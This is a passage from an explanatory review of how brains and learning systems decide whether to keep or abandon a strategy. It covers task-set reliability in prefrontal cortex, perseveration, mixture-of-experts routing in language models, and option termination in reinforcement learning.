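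The evidence best supports Lee and colleagues' comparison of how reliable planning and habit have been, with an added allowance for the stakes and for the time and effort of planning. Reliability alone can't explain why people plan more for larger rewards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps planning running even when habit is in control, which would waste the effort that habit is supposed to save. They suspect that planning eventually stops in everyday life.

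The case for a physically separate arbitrator is weaker. It rests mainly on correlations in brain scans from one group of researchers, and Wang and Averbeck's network worked without a separate arbitrator. The evidence also doesn't clearly favour past errors over the variances that Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed, since both usually rise and fall together. Past errors have a practical advantage because they can reveal when a system is confident but wrong.

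They can do so only after the errors have occurred. Hearing about the new bridge doesn't make the commuter's habit less accurate about the left-hand road, so an arbitrator that relied only on past errors would leave the habit in control too. The same is true of the agent in the running example, whose habit of playing safe would have a perfect record whichever model was correct.

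## Keeping or dropping a strategy in human cognitive control

People often have to decide whether a strategy still works. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, give the example of a lottery ticket seller whose pitch succeeds for a while and then starts to fail. The seller can adjust the pitch, return to an earlier one or invent a new one.

Psychologists call a learned strategy of this kind a task set. In Collins and Koechlin's theory it has three parts:

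- **Selective mapping:** how rewarding each action is in response to each stimulus.
- **Predictive mapping:** how likely each outcome is after that action.
- **Contextual mapping:** which surrounding cues suggest that the strategy will work, such as a customer carrying an umbrella.

A single task set can support both habit and planning. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (Soltani and Koechlin, 2021) argues that the brain's main choice is between task sets, and that switching between them can look like a mixture of habit and planning.

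### How a strategy loses control

In this theory, the brain keeps track of the active strategy and a few alternatives. Each has a reliability, which is the probability that the current situation matches the one the strategy was learned in. Control passes between them as follows:

1. The active strategy selects an action, and it alone learns from the result.
2. The brain updates the reliability of every monitored strategy by Bayes's theorem, according to how well each one predicted the outcome.
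3. The active strategy stays in control while its reliability is above 0.5.
4. If its reliability falls below 0.5 and an alternative's is above 0.5, the alternative takes over.
5. If no strategy is above 0.5, the brain creates a new one by mixing strategies from long-term memory, giving more weight to those that fit the present cues.
6. The new strategy acts on a trial basis. The brain confirms it if its reliability passes 0.5 before any alternative's does, and otherwise discards it.

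A strategy on trial stays in control even when its reliability is low enough that an established strategy would be removed, because it starts with a reliability of one-third or less and has to learn before it can predict well. If confirming the new strategy would give the brain more strategies than it can monitor, the brain stops monitoring the least recently used one but keeps it in long-term memory.

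*An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) suggests that these abilities evolved in stages. Rodents evaluate only the active strategy, and only after seeing the results of their actions. Non-human primates can also use cues to drop a strategy before it fails. Only humans monitor alternative strategies, so only they can switch to one they already know without first building a new one.

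### An absolute test

In this theory, the brain compares the strategies it knows and also estimates the probability that none of them fits. To make that estimate, it needs to know how likely an outcome would be in an unfamiliar situation. Collins and Koechlin assume that the brain treats all outcomes as equally likely in such a situation.

Suppose there are two strategies, and each predicts that its own action will succeed 90% of the time and that the other's will fail 90% of the time. In an unfamiliar situation, success and failure each have a probability of 0.5. Ignoring any further change in the situation, the reliabilities might develop like this:

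| Event | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Neither fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 is in control | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| It fails once | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| It fails again, so strategy 2 takes over | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Strategy 2 fails once | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

If the brain only compared the two strategies, it would keep strategy 1, which is still twice as likely to fit as strategy 2 despite having just failed twice. Under the absolute test, neither strategy is more likely than not to fit, so the brain tries something new. Like the specification tests described earlier, this rule can reject a model before a better one is available, but it doesn't erase the rejected strategy.

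The test can also trigger a search when a known strategy would have worked. If strategy 1 had two alternatives, each with an initial reliability of 0.025, each would reach only 0.33 after strategy 1 failed a second time. The brain would then create a new strategy even if one of the alternatives was right. Collins and Koechlin note that this fits earlier findings that people switch back and forth among three tasks less easily than between two.

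The default assumption about unfamiliar situations causes a different problem when outcomes really are unpredictable. A strategy that correctly predicts a 50% chance of success predicts no better than that assumption, so its accuracy never raises its reliability.

Reliability also measures prediction, not reward, so the safe payoff in the running example doesn't count against model A. But the lock-in could still end, because the theory allows for the situation changing between trials and so moves a little probability from every possibility to the others after each one. Suppose the agent considers A, B and "neither", all three predict the safe payoff equally well, and the chance of a change is 3% a round. A's reliability would then fall from 0.9 to below 0.5 after 27 rounds, and the agent would try a new strategy, which might include the risky action. This would take much longer if the agent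 had come to believe its world was stable.

### Testing the theory

Collins and Koechlin tested the theory on 22 people. On each trial, the person saw one of three digits and pressed one of four buttons. Each digit had one correct button, which gave positive feedback 90% of the time, while the other buttons gave it 10% of the time. After 36 to 54 trials, the correct button for every digit changed without warning.

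Each participant did two sessions on separate days. In one, the correct combination was new after almost every change, while in the other, the same three combinations kept returning. People adapted faster when combinations returned, although nobody had told them about the difference. Soon after a change in that session, a success with one digit made a correct response to a different digit more likely on the next trial. People were evidently recalling whole combinations, since relearning each digit separately wouldn't produce this effect.

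The researchers compared their full model with simpler ones:

| Model | Main difference from the full model | Average number of strategies monitored in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | Has one strategy and keeps adjusting it | 1 |
| FORGET | Reuses a fixed set of strategies, which fade when unused | 2.2 |
| MAX | Creates new strategies but doesn't put them on trial | 1.4 |
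| PROBE (full model) | – | 3.3 |

PROBE fitted people's choices best, and only PROBE reproduced the difference between the two sessions. FORGET and MAX could produce a similar difference if they monitored three strategies, but then, when the combinations were new, they kept repeating old responses much longer than people did.

A second experiment, with 49 people, added colours that hinted at the correct combination, and the estimate was 3.2 strategies. A third, with 30 people, used four returning combinations instead of three. The estimate was 3.4, but people did no better with the returning combinations than with new ones, which suggests that four were too many to track. Collins and Koechlin conclude that people can monitor about three established strategies, or four including one on trial. This figure is an average from a fitted model, and some individuals had lower estimates.

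Simpler explanations may be enough for simpler tasks. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* examines tasks with two options, one of which is better at any given time. The best-fitting models have no task sets. When one option does badly, they lower its value and raise the other's, which can produce fast switching. But this update doesn't explain why success with one digit would help with another, unless the model also links the digits.

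The assumption that people learn only the strategy they are using may be too strict. Soltani and Koechlin themselves describe a study in which people gradually learned a second strategy while the first was still guiding their behaviour. A strategy that people can learn before it takes control needs a shorter trial once it does.

### What happens in the brain

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014) combined the model with brain scans in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*. According to Inserm's *How does the brain adapt to different situations?* (2014), 40 volunteers aged 18 to 26 did a task resembling the code-breaking game Mastermind. Koechlin told Medical Xpress (*Upfront and personal*, 2014) that people created, confirmed or rejected a strategy only about 30 times in 1,500 trials, so his team tested roughly twice as many people as usual, in two sessions each.

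The scans suggested that different regions of the frontal lobes do different parts of the job:

| Region | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Tracks the reliability of the active strategy |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Detects when that strategy becomes unreliable and triggers a new one |
| Frontopolar cortex | Tracks two or three alternatives |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Detects when an alternative becomes reliable and retrieves it |
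| Ventral striatum (below the cortex) | Responds when a new strategy proves reliable and helps store it |

On this evidence, the judge of the active strategy is separate from the judge of its rivals.

Domenech, Rheims and Koechlin (2020), in *Neural mechanisms resolving exploitation-exploration dilemmas in the medial prefrontal cortex*, studied the moment of switching more closely. They recorded from electrodes implanted in six people with epilepsy. According to the model, most switches came two to eight trials after the combination changed. Until the switch, about 85% of responses followed the old combination. On the next trial, that share dropped to about 40%, and responses slowed by about a tenth of a second. The model wasn't based on reaction times, so the slowing is independent evidence that something changed at that point.

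Activity in the ventromedial region rose just before the feedback that led to a switch. When the feedback arrived, the dorsomedial region didn't show its usual learning signal. Domenech and colleagues infer that once a strategy's reliability is close to 0.5, the brain prepares to treat the next result as a possible reason to abandon the strategy rather than as information for improving it. This would prevent the brain from responding to evidence against a failing strategy with repeated small adjustments. But the sample was tiny, and the model itself determined which trials counted as switches.

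*No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex* (Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko, 2025) reports an inconclusive test of the right frontopolar cortex's causal role. The experiment applied a weak electric current intended to suppress this region. If the region tracks alternatives, suppressing it should make people worse at retrieving them and so increase exploration. The researchers found no such effect in 42 people (p = 0.70 for the number of exploratory trials). They also found no change in blood oxygen near the stimulated area, so the current may have been too weak.

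Earlier stimulation studies are a bigger problem for the theory. Timokhov and colleagues cite two in which suppressing the frontopolar cortex reduced exploration, the opposite of what they had predicted. Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of exploration. In at least one of those studies, people explored by choosing among options they already knew about, whereas in Koechlin's theory exploration means building a new strategy.

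### Perseveration

Perseveration means continuing with a strategy after evidence that it no longer works. The standard test for it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts up to 128 cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which, and hears only whether each choice was right or wrong. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends early if the person completes six of these runs, called categories.

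Continuing to use the old rule after negative feedback counts as a perseverative error. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* describes a scoring method that excludes the first mistake after the rule changes, because the person has had no chance to notice the change. The score therefore measures how entrenched a strategy is, meaning how many times someone has to hear "wrong" before changing it.

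Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner gave the test to patients before and after brain surgery, in work published in the 1960s:

| Area removed | Categories before | Categories after | Total errors before | Total errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal cortex | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal and temporal cortex | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
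| Posterior cortex | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

Only the first group became much worse. But these figures cover all errors, so they don't show how much of the decline was perseveration.

Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019), in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, looked for the cause of perseverative errors in 328 patients with brain damage. In their model, a person gives each sorting rule a weight between 0 and 1. After hearing "wrong", the person updates the weights a like this:

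a_new = (1 − p) × a + p × s

Here s shifts weight towards the rules that the last choice didn't follow, and p is the person's sensitivity to being told "wrong". Suppose colour has a weight of 0.9 and the other two rules have 0.05 each. If the person keeps choosing piles that match only on colour, colour stops having the largest weight after two "wrongs" when p is 0.5, and after ten when p is 0.1. If p is 0, the weights never change and entrenchment becomes lock-in, even though the person gets evidence with every card.

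Damage to the right prefrontal cortex, especially the white matter beneath it, was associated with more perseverative errors and a lower p. The result held in a subset of 239 patients with equal amounts of damage on the left and right. Gläscher and colleagues found no such association for sensitivity to hearing "right". Patients with right prefrontal damage apparently received the evidence but gave it too little weight.

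People may perseverate on the test for reasons other than entrenchment, such as not understanding that rules can change or attending to only one feature of the cards. The test isn't a pure measure of frontal damage either. Gläscher and colleagues acknowledge that a few studies found frontal patients no worse at it than other patients, though they consider many earlier studies too small. They also tested only one basic model, and might have identified a different cause with another.

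### Stability against flexibility

Some entrenchment was useful in Collins and Koechlin's experiments, because a correct response still brought negative feedback 10% of the time. Suppose a person abandons a strategy after a fixed number of failures in a row:

| Failures in a row needed | Average trials before dropping a correct strategy | Average trials before dropping an outdated strategy |
|---|---|---|
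| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 3.7 |

Combinations lasted about 45 trials, so someone who switched after a single failure would usually abandon a correct combination several times before it changed. Waiting for a third failure delays the switch by only a few trials after each real change. People in the experiments behaved roughly this way, with exploratory responses peaking three or four trials after a change.

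The best balance between keeping and dropping a strategy depends on whether old situations return. About a third of the people in the first two experiments couldn't recall the three returning combinations afterwards. In the fitted model, these people differed from the others mainly in giving new strategies a larger head start. They accepted a new strategy quickly and relearned old combinations from scratch. This made them slower when a familiar combination returned, but in the second experiment they were faster than the others when the combination was new. Participants overall gave new strategies a larger head start than was ideal for the task, so a new strategy can also become entrenched before it has much of a record.

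### How strongly to hold a strategy

In Koechlin's theory, a strategy is either in control or not. In practice, people can also apply the same strategy with more or less effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen addressed this in 2013 with their theory of the expected value of control. They proposed that the brain chooses both which task to pursue and how intensely to pursue it, by comparing the likely benefits with the cost of the effort:

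EVC(signal, situation) = Σ P(outcome | signal, situation) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

A control signal specifies a task and an intensity. For example, suppose someone has to name the colour of the ink in which a different colour word appears. The habit of reading the word interferes, and more intense control reduces the interference. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Intensity | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of effort | EVC if a correct answer earns 5 | EVC if a correct answer earns 50 |
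|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 0 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 44.5 |
| High | 95% | 1.5 | 3.25 | 46 |

Medium intensity is best for the small reward and high intensity for the large one. A person can therefore hold a strategy more firmly because it is worth more, without becoming more certain that it fits the situation.

The theory assigns this calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the same medial frontal area that Koechlin and colleagues connect with abandoning a strategy. ANR's *Adaptation vs Interruption*, a project summary from France's national research agency, calls the area's function "deeply controversial" and lists the expected value of control, exploration and conflict monitoring among the proposals. The project's hypothesis is that the area both adjusts the current strategy and interrupts it.

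Unlike reliability, the expected value of control depends on payoffs, so using it could lead a person to drop a strategy even if that strategy predicts its own poor results perfectly. But the person still has to estimate what a different strategy would achieve, and that estimate would be too low if the active model were as pessimistic as A.

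## Gates and experts in mixtures of experts

In Collins and Koechlin's theory, only the strategy in control learns from the result. A mixture of experts can divide both control and learning among several models. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed the design in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) because a single neural network tends to learn several different subtasks slowly, as training on one disturbs the others.

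Their system has several networks called experts, which all receive the same input and each produce an answer. Another network, the gate, gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Once the correct answer is known, each expert gets a responsibility, which is its gate weight times its fit, divided by the total for all the experts:

h_i = p_i × exp(−e_i/2) / Σ p_j × exp(−e_j/2)

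Here p_i is the gate's weight for expert i and e_i is the expert's squared error. This is Bayes's theorem, with the gate weight as the prior and the fit as the likelihood.

Suppose the gate weights two experts equally, and their squared errors are 1 and 2. Their fits are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so their responsibilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Training moves each expert's answer towards the correct one in proportion to its responsibility times its error, which is 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 for the better expert and 0.38 × 1.41 = 0.53 for the worse one. The better expert therefore learns more from this case. Training also moves the gate weights towards the responsibilities. With a learning rate of 1, the better expert's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so the gate will choose it more often for similar inputs.

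If the gate had started with a weight of only 0.1 on the better expert, that expert's responsibility would have been 0.15. Its weight would still have risen, because 0.15 is more than 0.1. Every expert produces an output for every training case, so a low weight delays a handover but doesn't prevent it. In the meantime, though, the expert with the higher weight does most of the learning, and it may become the better one before its weight falls below the other's.

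### Specialisation and collapse

Jacobs and colleagues tested the design on recordings of 75 people saying four vowels, which formed two pairs of easily confused sounds. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Small differences between them then grew until some handled one pair and some the other. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data to reach the target error, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for two single networks of similar size. All the systems correctly classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers.

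In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with weights close to zero, which did no harm because the task needed only two or three. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, even found this useful in a version with ten vowels. The mixture misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for a single network, and they attribute part of this advantage to the mixture in effect discarding its surplus experts. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, one expert typically handled most of the men and another most of the children, while the women were spread over several.

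The same process is harmful if it shuts out experts that could have become useful. The gate gives more weight to experts that do well, and experts improve most on the cases where they get more weight, so a small early lead can grow. This can lead to routing collapse, where a few experts receive nearly all the inputs.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, calculated how long a neglected expert takes to recover. In their simplest case there are two experts, and the neglected one has become better by a constant amount Δ. Its share of the gate's weight, p, then grows at the rate

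2 × p² × (1 − p)² × Δ

The share appears squared because it slows recovery in two ways. A neglected expert contributes little to the output, so the error carries little information about it, and a given change in the gate's score for that expert barely moves a share that is close to zero. With Δ = 1, recovery takes this long:

| Starting share | Time to reach a share of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 |
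| 1% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 506 |

Recovery can be much faster with three or more experts. If the experts with the largest shares perform worst, their scores fall, which raises the neglected expert's share. Each tenfold cut in that expert's starting share may then add a fixed amount to the recovery time instead of multiplying it by ten.

Xu and colleagues also proved that in a simplified model whose experts keep learning, every expert ends up with a share above zero, though that share may be tiny. The experts can also learn to give the right answer before the gate has redistributed much weight, and nothing then drives the gate to change further.

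### Experts that are world models

A gate has to predict from the input alone which expert will do well. In the late 1990s, Daniel Wolpert, Mitsuo Kawato and Masahiko Haruno developed an alternative as a theory of how the brain controls movement. Each expert has its own world model, and the expert whose model has been predicting best gets the most control.

*Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) extended this idea to agents that learn from reward. Each module combines a world model with a controller. The formula for responsibility is the same, except that fit now means how well the module predicted the latest change in the environment. A module's responsibility determines its share of the overall prediction and of the action, and how much its world model and controller learn from the result.

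In one test, an agent hunted prey that moved in one of four diagonal directions. Four modules each came to specialise in one direction, and the agent caught the prey in close to the minimum number of steps. A similar system that selected modules by the accuracy of their value estimates did no better than an agent without modules. Doya and colleagues suggest that when the prey is far away, its direction hardly affects the expected reward, but its movement still shows which module is right.

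Another test used a pendulum that a weak motor had to swing upright. When the pendulum stayed the same, modules often duplicated one another. In six of ten runs, two learned the lower part of the swing and two learned the upper part. The researchers then alternated this pendulum with one ten times as long. Performance on both was poor at first, but after about 80 trials the duplicates began to specialise in different pendulums. Spare modules can be useful if the world changes later. Doya and colleagues kept each module simple because a very flexible one might take over most of the task.

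A module's prior is its previous responsibility raised to a power α between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the priors add up to 1. This favours modules that already had high responsibility, to prevent constant switching. The resulting entrenchment is limited when α is below 1. If α is 0.8, as in the hunting task, and each observation is twice as probable under module 1 as under module 2, the odds in favour of module 1 never exceed 32 to 1. If observations then become twice as probable under module 2, it overtakes module 1 after four of them. With α = 1, module 2 would need more than 100 such observations to overtake module 1 after 100 that favoured module 1.

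This gradual forgetting would also end the lock-in in the running example. If A starts with a responsibility of 0.90, B's responsibility rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after one safe round and to 0.33 after five. Responsibility is also a share of control, so the agent soon takes the risky action and learns about it. But it forgets what it learns, so it never settles on B permanently.

Errors in predicting the environment can't reveal a change of goal if the environment still behaves as before. A later theory, in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, also includes errors in predicting reward. It proposes that a network in the prefrontal cortex calculates the responsibilities, which would make that network a separate judge.

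### Sparse routing in language models

Large language models use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that such models can use only 2–15% of their parameters, the numbers set by training, on each input. They process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each expert layer, the gate, or router, handles a token in three steps:

1. It calculates a score for every expert.
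2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1. Only these experts run, and the layer combines their outputs using the weights.

For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them for each token.

Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the third doesn't run. Training adjusts each score according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. A tiny change in the third score has no effect, so training doesn't adjust it, even if the third expert would have given the best answer. The third expert doesn't learn from this token either. It can still be selected later if the second expert's score for similar tokens falls below 0.9, but that wouldn't depend on how well the third expert would perform.

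An expert that the router rarely selects gets little training, so it may stay poor enough to justify the neglect. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error:

penalty = λ × n × Σ f_i × P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is the average probability the router assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and k = 1, the penalty is λ if the experts are used equally and almost 4λ if one expert receives every token. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a strong penalty can make the model worse at its main task by hindering specialisation.

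Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, balanced the experts without a penalty. They add a bias b_i to each expert's score when selecting the top k, but leave it out when weighting the outputs. After each batch of training text, the bias changes by a fixed step u:

b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

With the preferred step of 0.001, an underused expert gains 0.002 per batch on an overused one. If it started 0.05 behind, it would catch up after 25 batches. In effect, this gives the underused expert a trial without first requiring evidence in its favour.

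Wang and colleagues compared this method with a moderate load-balancing loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Overload is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an even share, averaged over the layers.

| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Load-balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
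| 1 billion parameters | Adjusted biases | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Load-balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters | Adjusted biases | 7.92 | 4% |

The biases almost eliminated the imbalance, but the predictions improved by less than 1%. Using experts evenly also doesn't guarantee that they specialise clearly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found no clear match between tasks and experts after ordinary training, with or without a load-balancing loss. Adding a loss that rewarded sending each task to its own expert produced a clear match, but accuracy stayed about the same.

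### Does the router choose well?

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested routers by replaying Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems one token at a time. At the last expert layer, they compared the router's selection of eight experts with 32 other selections of eight, drawn at random with a preference for high-scoring experts. They counted a selection as best if it gave the highest probability to the token that came next in the solution. They called a token confident if its average probability under the 32 alternatives was above 90%, ambiguous if it was 50–90%, and fragile if it was at most 50%.

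| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's selection was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, router's selection | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best selection | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

A random pick from the 33 selections would be the best about 3% of the time, so by this measure the router did worse than chance on fragile tokens. Its selections ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, so most were middling. Three other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 25 percentage points on fragile tokens.

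Yoon and colleagues blame what they call a counterfactual blind spot, meaning that training measures the error only for the experts that ran. Load balancing can make the router send tokens to neglected experts more often, but it doesn't fix this, because the penalty and the biases depend on how much the model uses each expert, not on which expert would have done better on a particular token.

The gap of 20 percentage points probably overstates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best selection after seeing the next token, and some selections may have come out best by luck. To test whether a router could learn to do better, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer selections that had done better on difficult tokens. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems when allowed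 several attempts, but the evidence on routing was mixed. When the researchers replayed the original solutions, the router's selection was the best on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability it gave the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%.

### Experts that select themselves

Before building the self-selecting experts described earlier, Lv and colleagues tried the idea on two existing models without retraining them. They removed the routers and ranked the experts by activation strength, the overall size of the numbers an expert produces partway through its calculation. With the best choice of where to measure this, Mixtral kept about 95% of its accuracy on two tests. Phi-3.5-MoE kept 71% on one and 49% on the other, so activation strength isn't always a good guide in a model that has learned to rely on a router.

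They then trained new models to select experts this way from the start. To save computation, each expert first compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and only the experts with the strongest lists continue. These are the results for models with 732 million parameters, with ranges covering four lengths of list:

| Selection method | Load-balancing loss | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
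|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | No | 43.28% |
| Ordinary router | Yes | 43.68% |
| Larger router | Yes | 43.71% |
| Self-selection | No | 43.77–44.39% |
| Self-selection | Yes | 44.04–44.46% |

Every self-selecting version scored higher on average than every version with a router, but by less than 1.2 percentage points. All the models scored close to chance on at least four of the eight tasks, so these averages are weak evidence. Better evidence is that most of the self-selecting versions had lower training error, and that self-selection also did better in a larger comparison at 4 billion parameters. The most accurate small version trained at 93% of the ordinary model's speed and used 13% more memory.

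Under self-selection, an expert could be chosen because its activations are strong, even if it doesn't suit the input. Lv and colleagues call such experts "egoistic". They tracked average activation strength during training and found that experts in the same layer soon reached similar levels, even without a load-balancing loss. Training probably discourages egoistic experts because the model's error increases when an expert is selected for inputs it handles badly. However, similar averages don't show that the expert with the strongest activations for a particular token is the best one for that token.

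*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* also drops the ranking. Each expert learns its own threshold and runs whenever its activation exceeds that threshold by a set margin. The thresholds start near zero so that all the experts can train before a growing penalty limits how many run. In models with about 90 million parameters, perplexity was 31.22 with an ordinary router, 30.00 with the method of Lv and colleagues and 28.33 with separate thresholds. At about 800 million parameters, perplexity fell from 24.58 with a router to 19.97 with separate thresholds, but average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose only from 40.00% to 40.76%.

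Neither method removes the blind spot. An expert that drops out still gets no information about how well it would have handled that token.

### How far the comparison goes

A router in a language model makes a new choice for every token in every layer, so no expert stays in control for long. In ordinary training on existing text, the next token is also the same whichever experts ran, unlike in the earlier problem of selecting among learners that generate their own data. The researchers could therefore get evidence about other experts by replaying a token through them, which took some extra computation. This makes the router more like the agent that doesn't read its display than the agent with no display.

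The experts also have no beliefs about one another, and the router has no model of what would happen if it chose differently. An external training process adjusts both the experts and the router to reduce a fixed measure of error. A neglected expert can stay neglected because training updates only the experts that were used. This is a form of entrenchment, but it doesn't come from a world model's predictions counting against that model's replacement.

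The modules of Doya and colleagues are closer to the case of model A, because their actions affect what evidence they later receive. A controller that runs for many steps before calling a stronger model is also closer to that case, because its earlier actions affect the situation in which it makes the call.

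## Controllers that end their own turn

A controller that runs for many steps needs a stopping rule, unlike an expert that a router picks for a single token. In many designs, the rule is part of the controller. The handover is temporary, so a bad choice of controller usually does less harm than permanently adopting a worse model. But a controller that never stops can keep better controllers from running.

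### Options

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, a controller with its own stopping rule is called an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option by three parts:

- **Policy:** how the option chooses actions while it runs.
- **Termination condition:** the probability β(s) that it stops on reaching state s.
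- **Initiation set:** the states in which it can start.

For example, an option for opening a door might reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. It could start only where there was a door, and would stop when the door was open. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

An agent can often do better by interrupting an option before it would normally stop. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that stops an option whenever it expects more future reward from choosing afresh than from continuing does at least as well as one that lets its options finish. In one test, each option headed straight for one of seven landmarks. The agent took 600 steps to reach its goal when it let each option finish, and 474 when it could interrupt them and cut the corners. The shortest possible route took 425 steps.

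The proof assumes that the values are correct. If the agent underestimates its other options, it may keep running a poor one.

### Learning when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn its options' policies and termination conditions from reward. For the termination conditions, the gradient of expected reward is

−Σ μ(s, o) × ∂β_o(s)/∂ϑ × A(s, o), where A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

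Here ϑ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine β, and μ(s, o) reflects how often the agent reaches state s while running option o, with later visits counting for less. Training makes stopping more likely when A, called the advantage, is negative, because continuing is then worth less than choosing afresh, and less likely when A is positive.

Suppose continuing is worth 4 and choosing again is worth 5, so the advantage of continuing is −1. With a learning rate of 1 and the usual sigmoid for β, one update raises a stopping probability of 50% to 56%. Passing 50% takes 14 updates from a starting probability of 10%, and about 110 from 1%. An option that has come to stop very rarely is therefore slow to learn to stop again, much as an expert that has lost most of its gate weight is slow to regain it.

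In a simulation of four connected rooms, the agent learned options that stopped mostly near the doorways, without being told that doorways mattered. When the researchers moved the goal, it recovered faster than agents without options.

### Stopping too often or never

Options trained this way tend to become shorter until they last only one step, which makes them ordinary actions. If the higher-level policy always chooses the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q in that state, so the advantage of the running option is at most zero. Training can then raise its stopping probability but never lower it. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) adds that random errors in the value estimates can make another option look better when it isn't.

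In the opposite failure, one option never stops and takes over the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that the agent then has only one policy, so it loses the benefit of options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes both failures and calls more general solutions an open area of research.

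A stopping rule can also prevent exploration. Suppose the agent in the running example has a safe option and a risky one, which it values at 0.5 and 0.3 a round, and its higher-level policy tries the risky option 5% of the time. Counting only the next round, choosing afresh is worth 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.49, while continuing to play safe is worth 0.5. The safe option therefore never stops, and the risky one is never tried. If B is correct, the agent loses 0.2 a round for ever, whereas an agent that stopped after every round would soon discover its mistake.

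In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) found that this kind of blocking can occur in the option-critic. In some cases its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the regret of an agent that always stops grows only logarithmically. They also found that options still improved performance when the agent had to stop at every step, so the learned stopping rule wasn't responsible for the benefit.

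The researchers attribute this to the policies inside the options, which hardly explore. In three-fifths of the states, a typical option's policy had settled on the first action that looked good. Adding options didn't improve any single one, but it reduced the chance that every option failed in the same state from 59% to 4%. When the researchers restored exploration within the options, one option was enough to solve the task.

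### Two remedies

Bacon and colleagues made their options last longer by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this in *When Waiting is not an Option* as a deliberation cost, η, for the computation needed to choose a new option. Training then makes stopping more likely only if continuing is worse than choosing afresh by more than η. This entrenches the current option on purpose, which is useful for the same reason that an agent shouldn't think further when the value of computation is negative.

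Without a deliberation cost, the stopping probability in their Atari experiments quickly rose to 100%. With one, the agent kept its options for longer, and in the maze game Amidar it changed them mainly at intersections. These were the final scores:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
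| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

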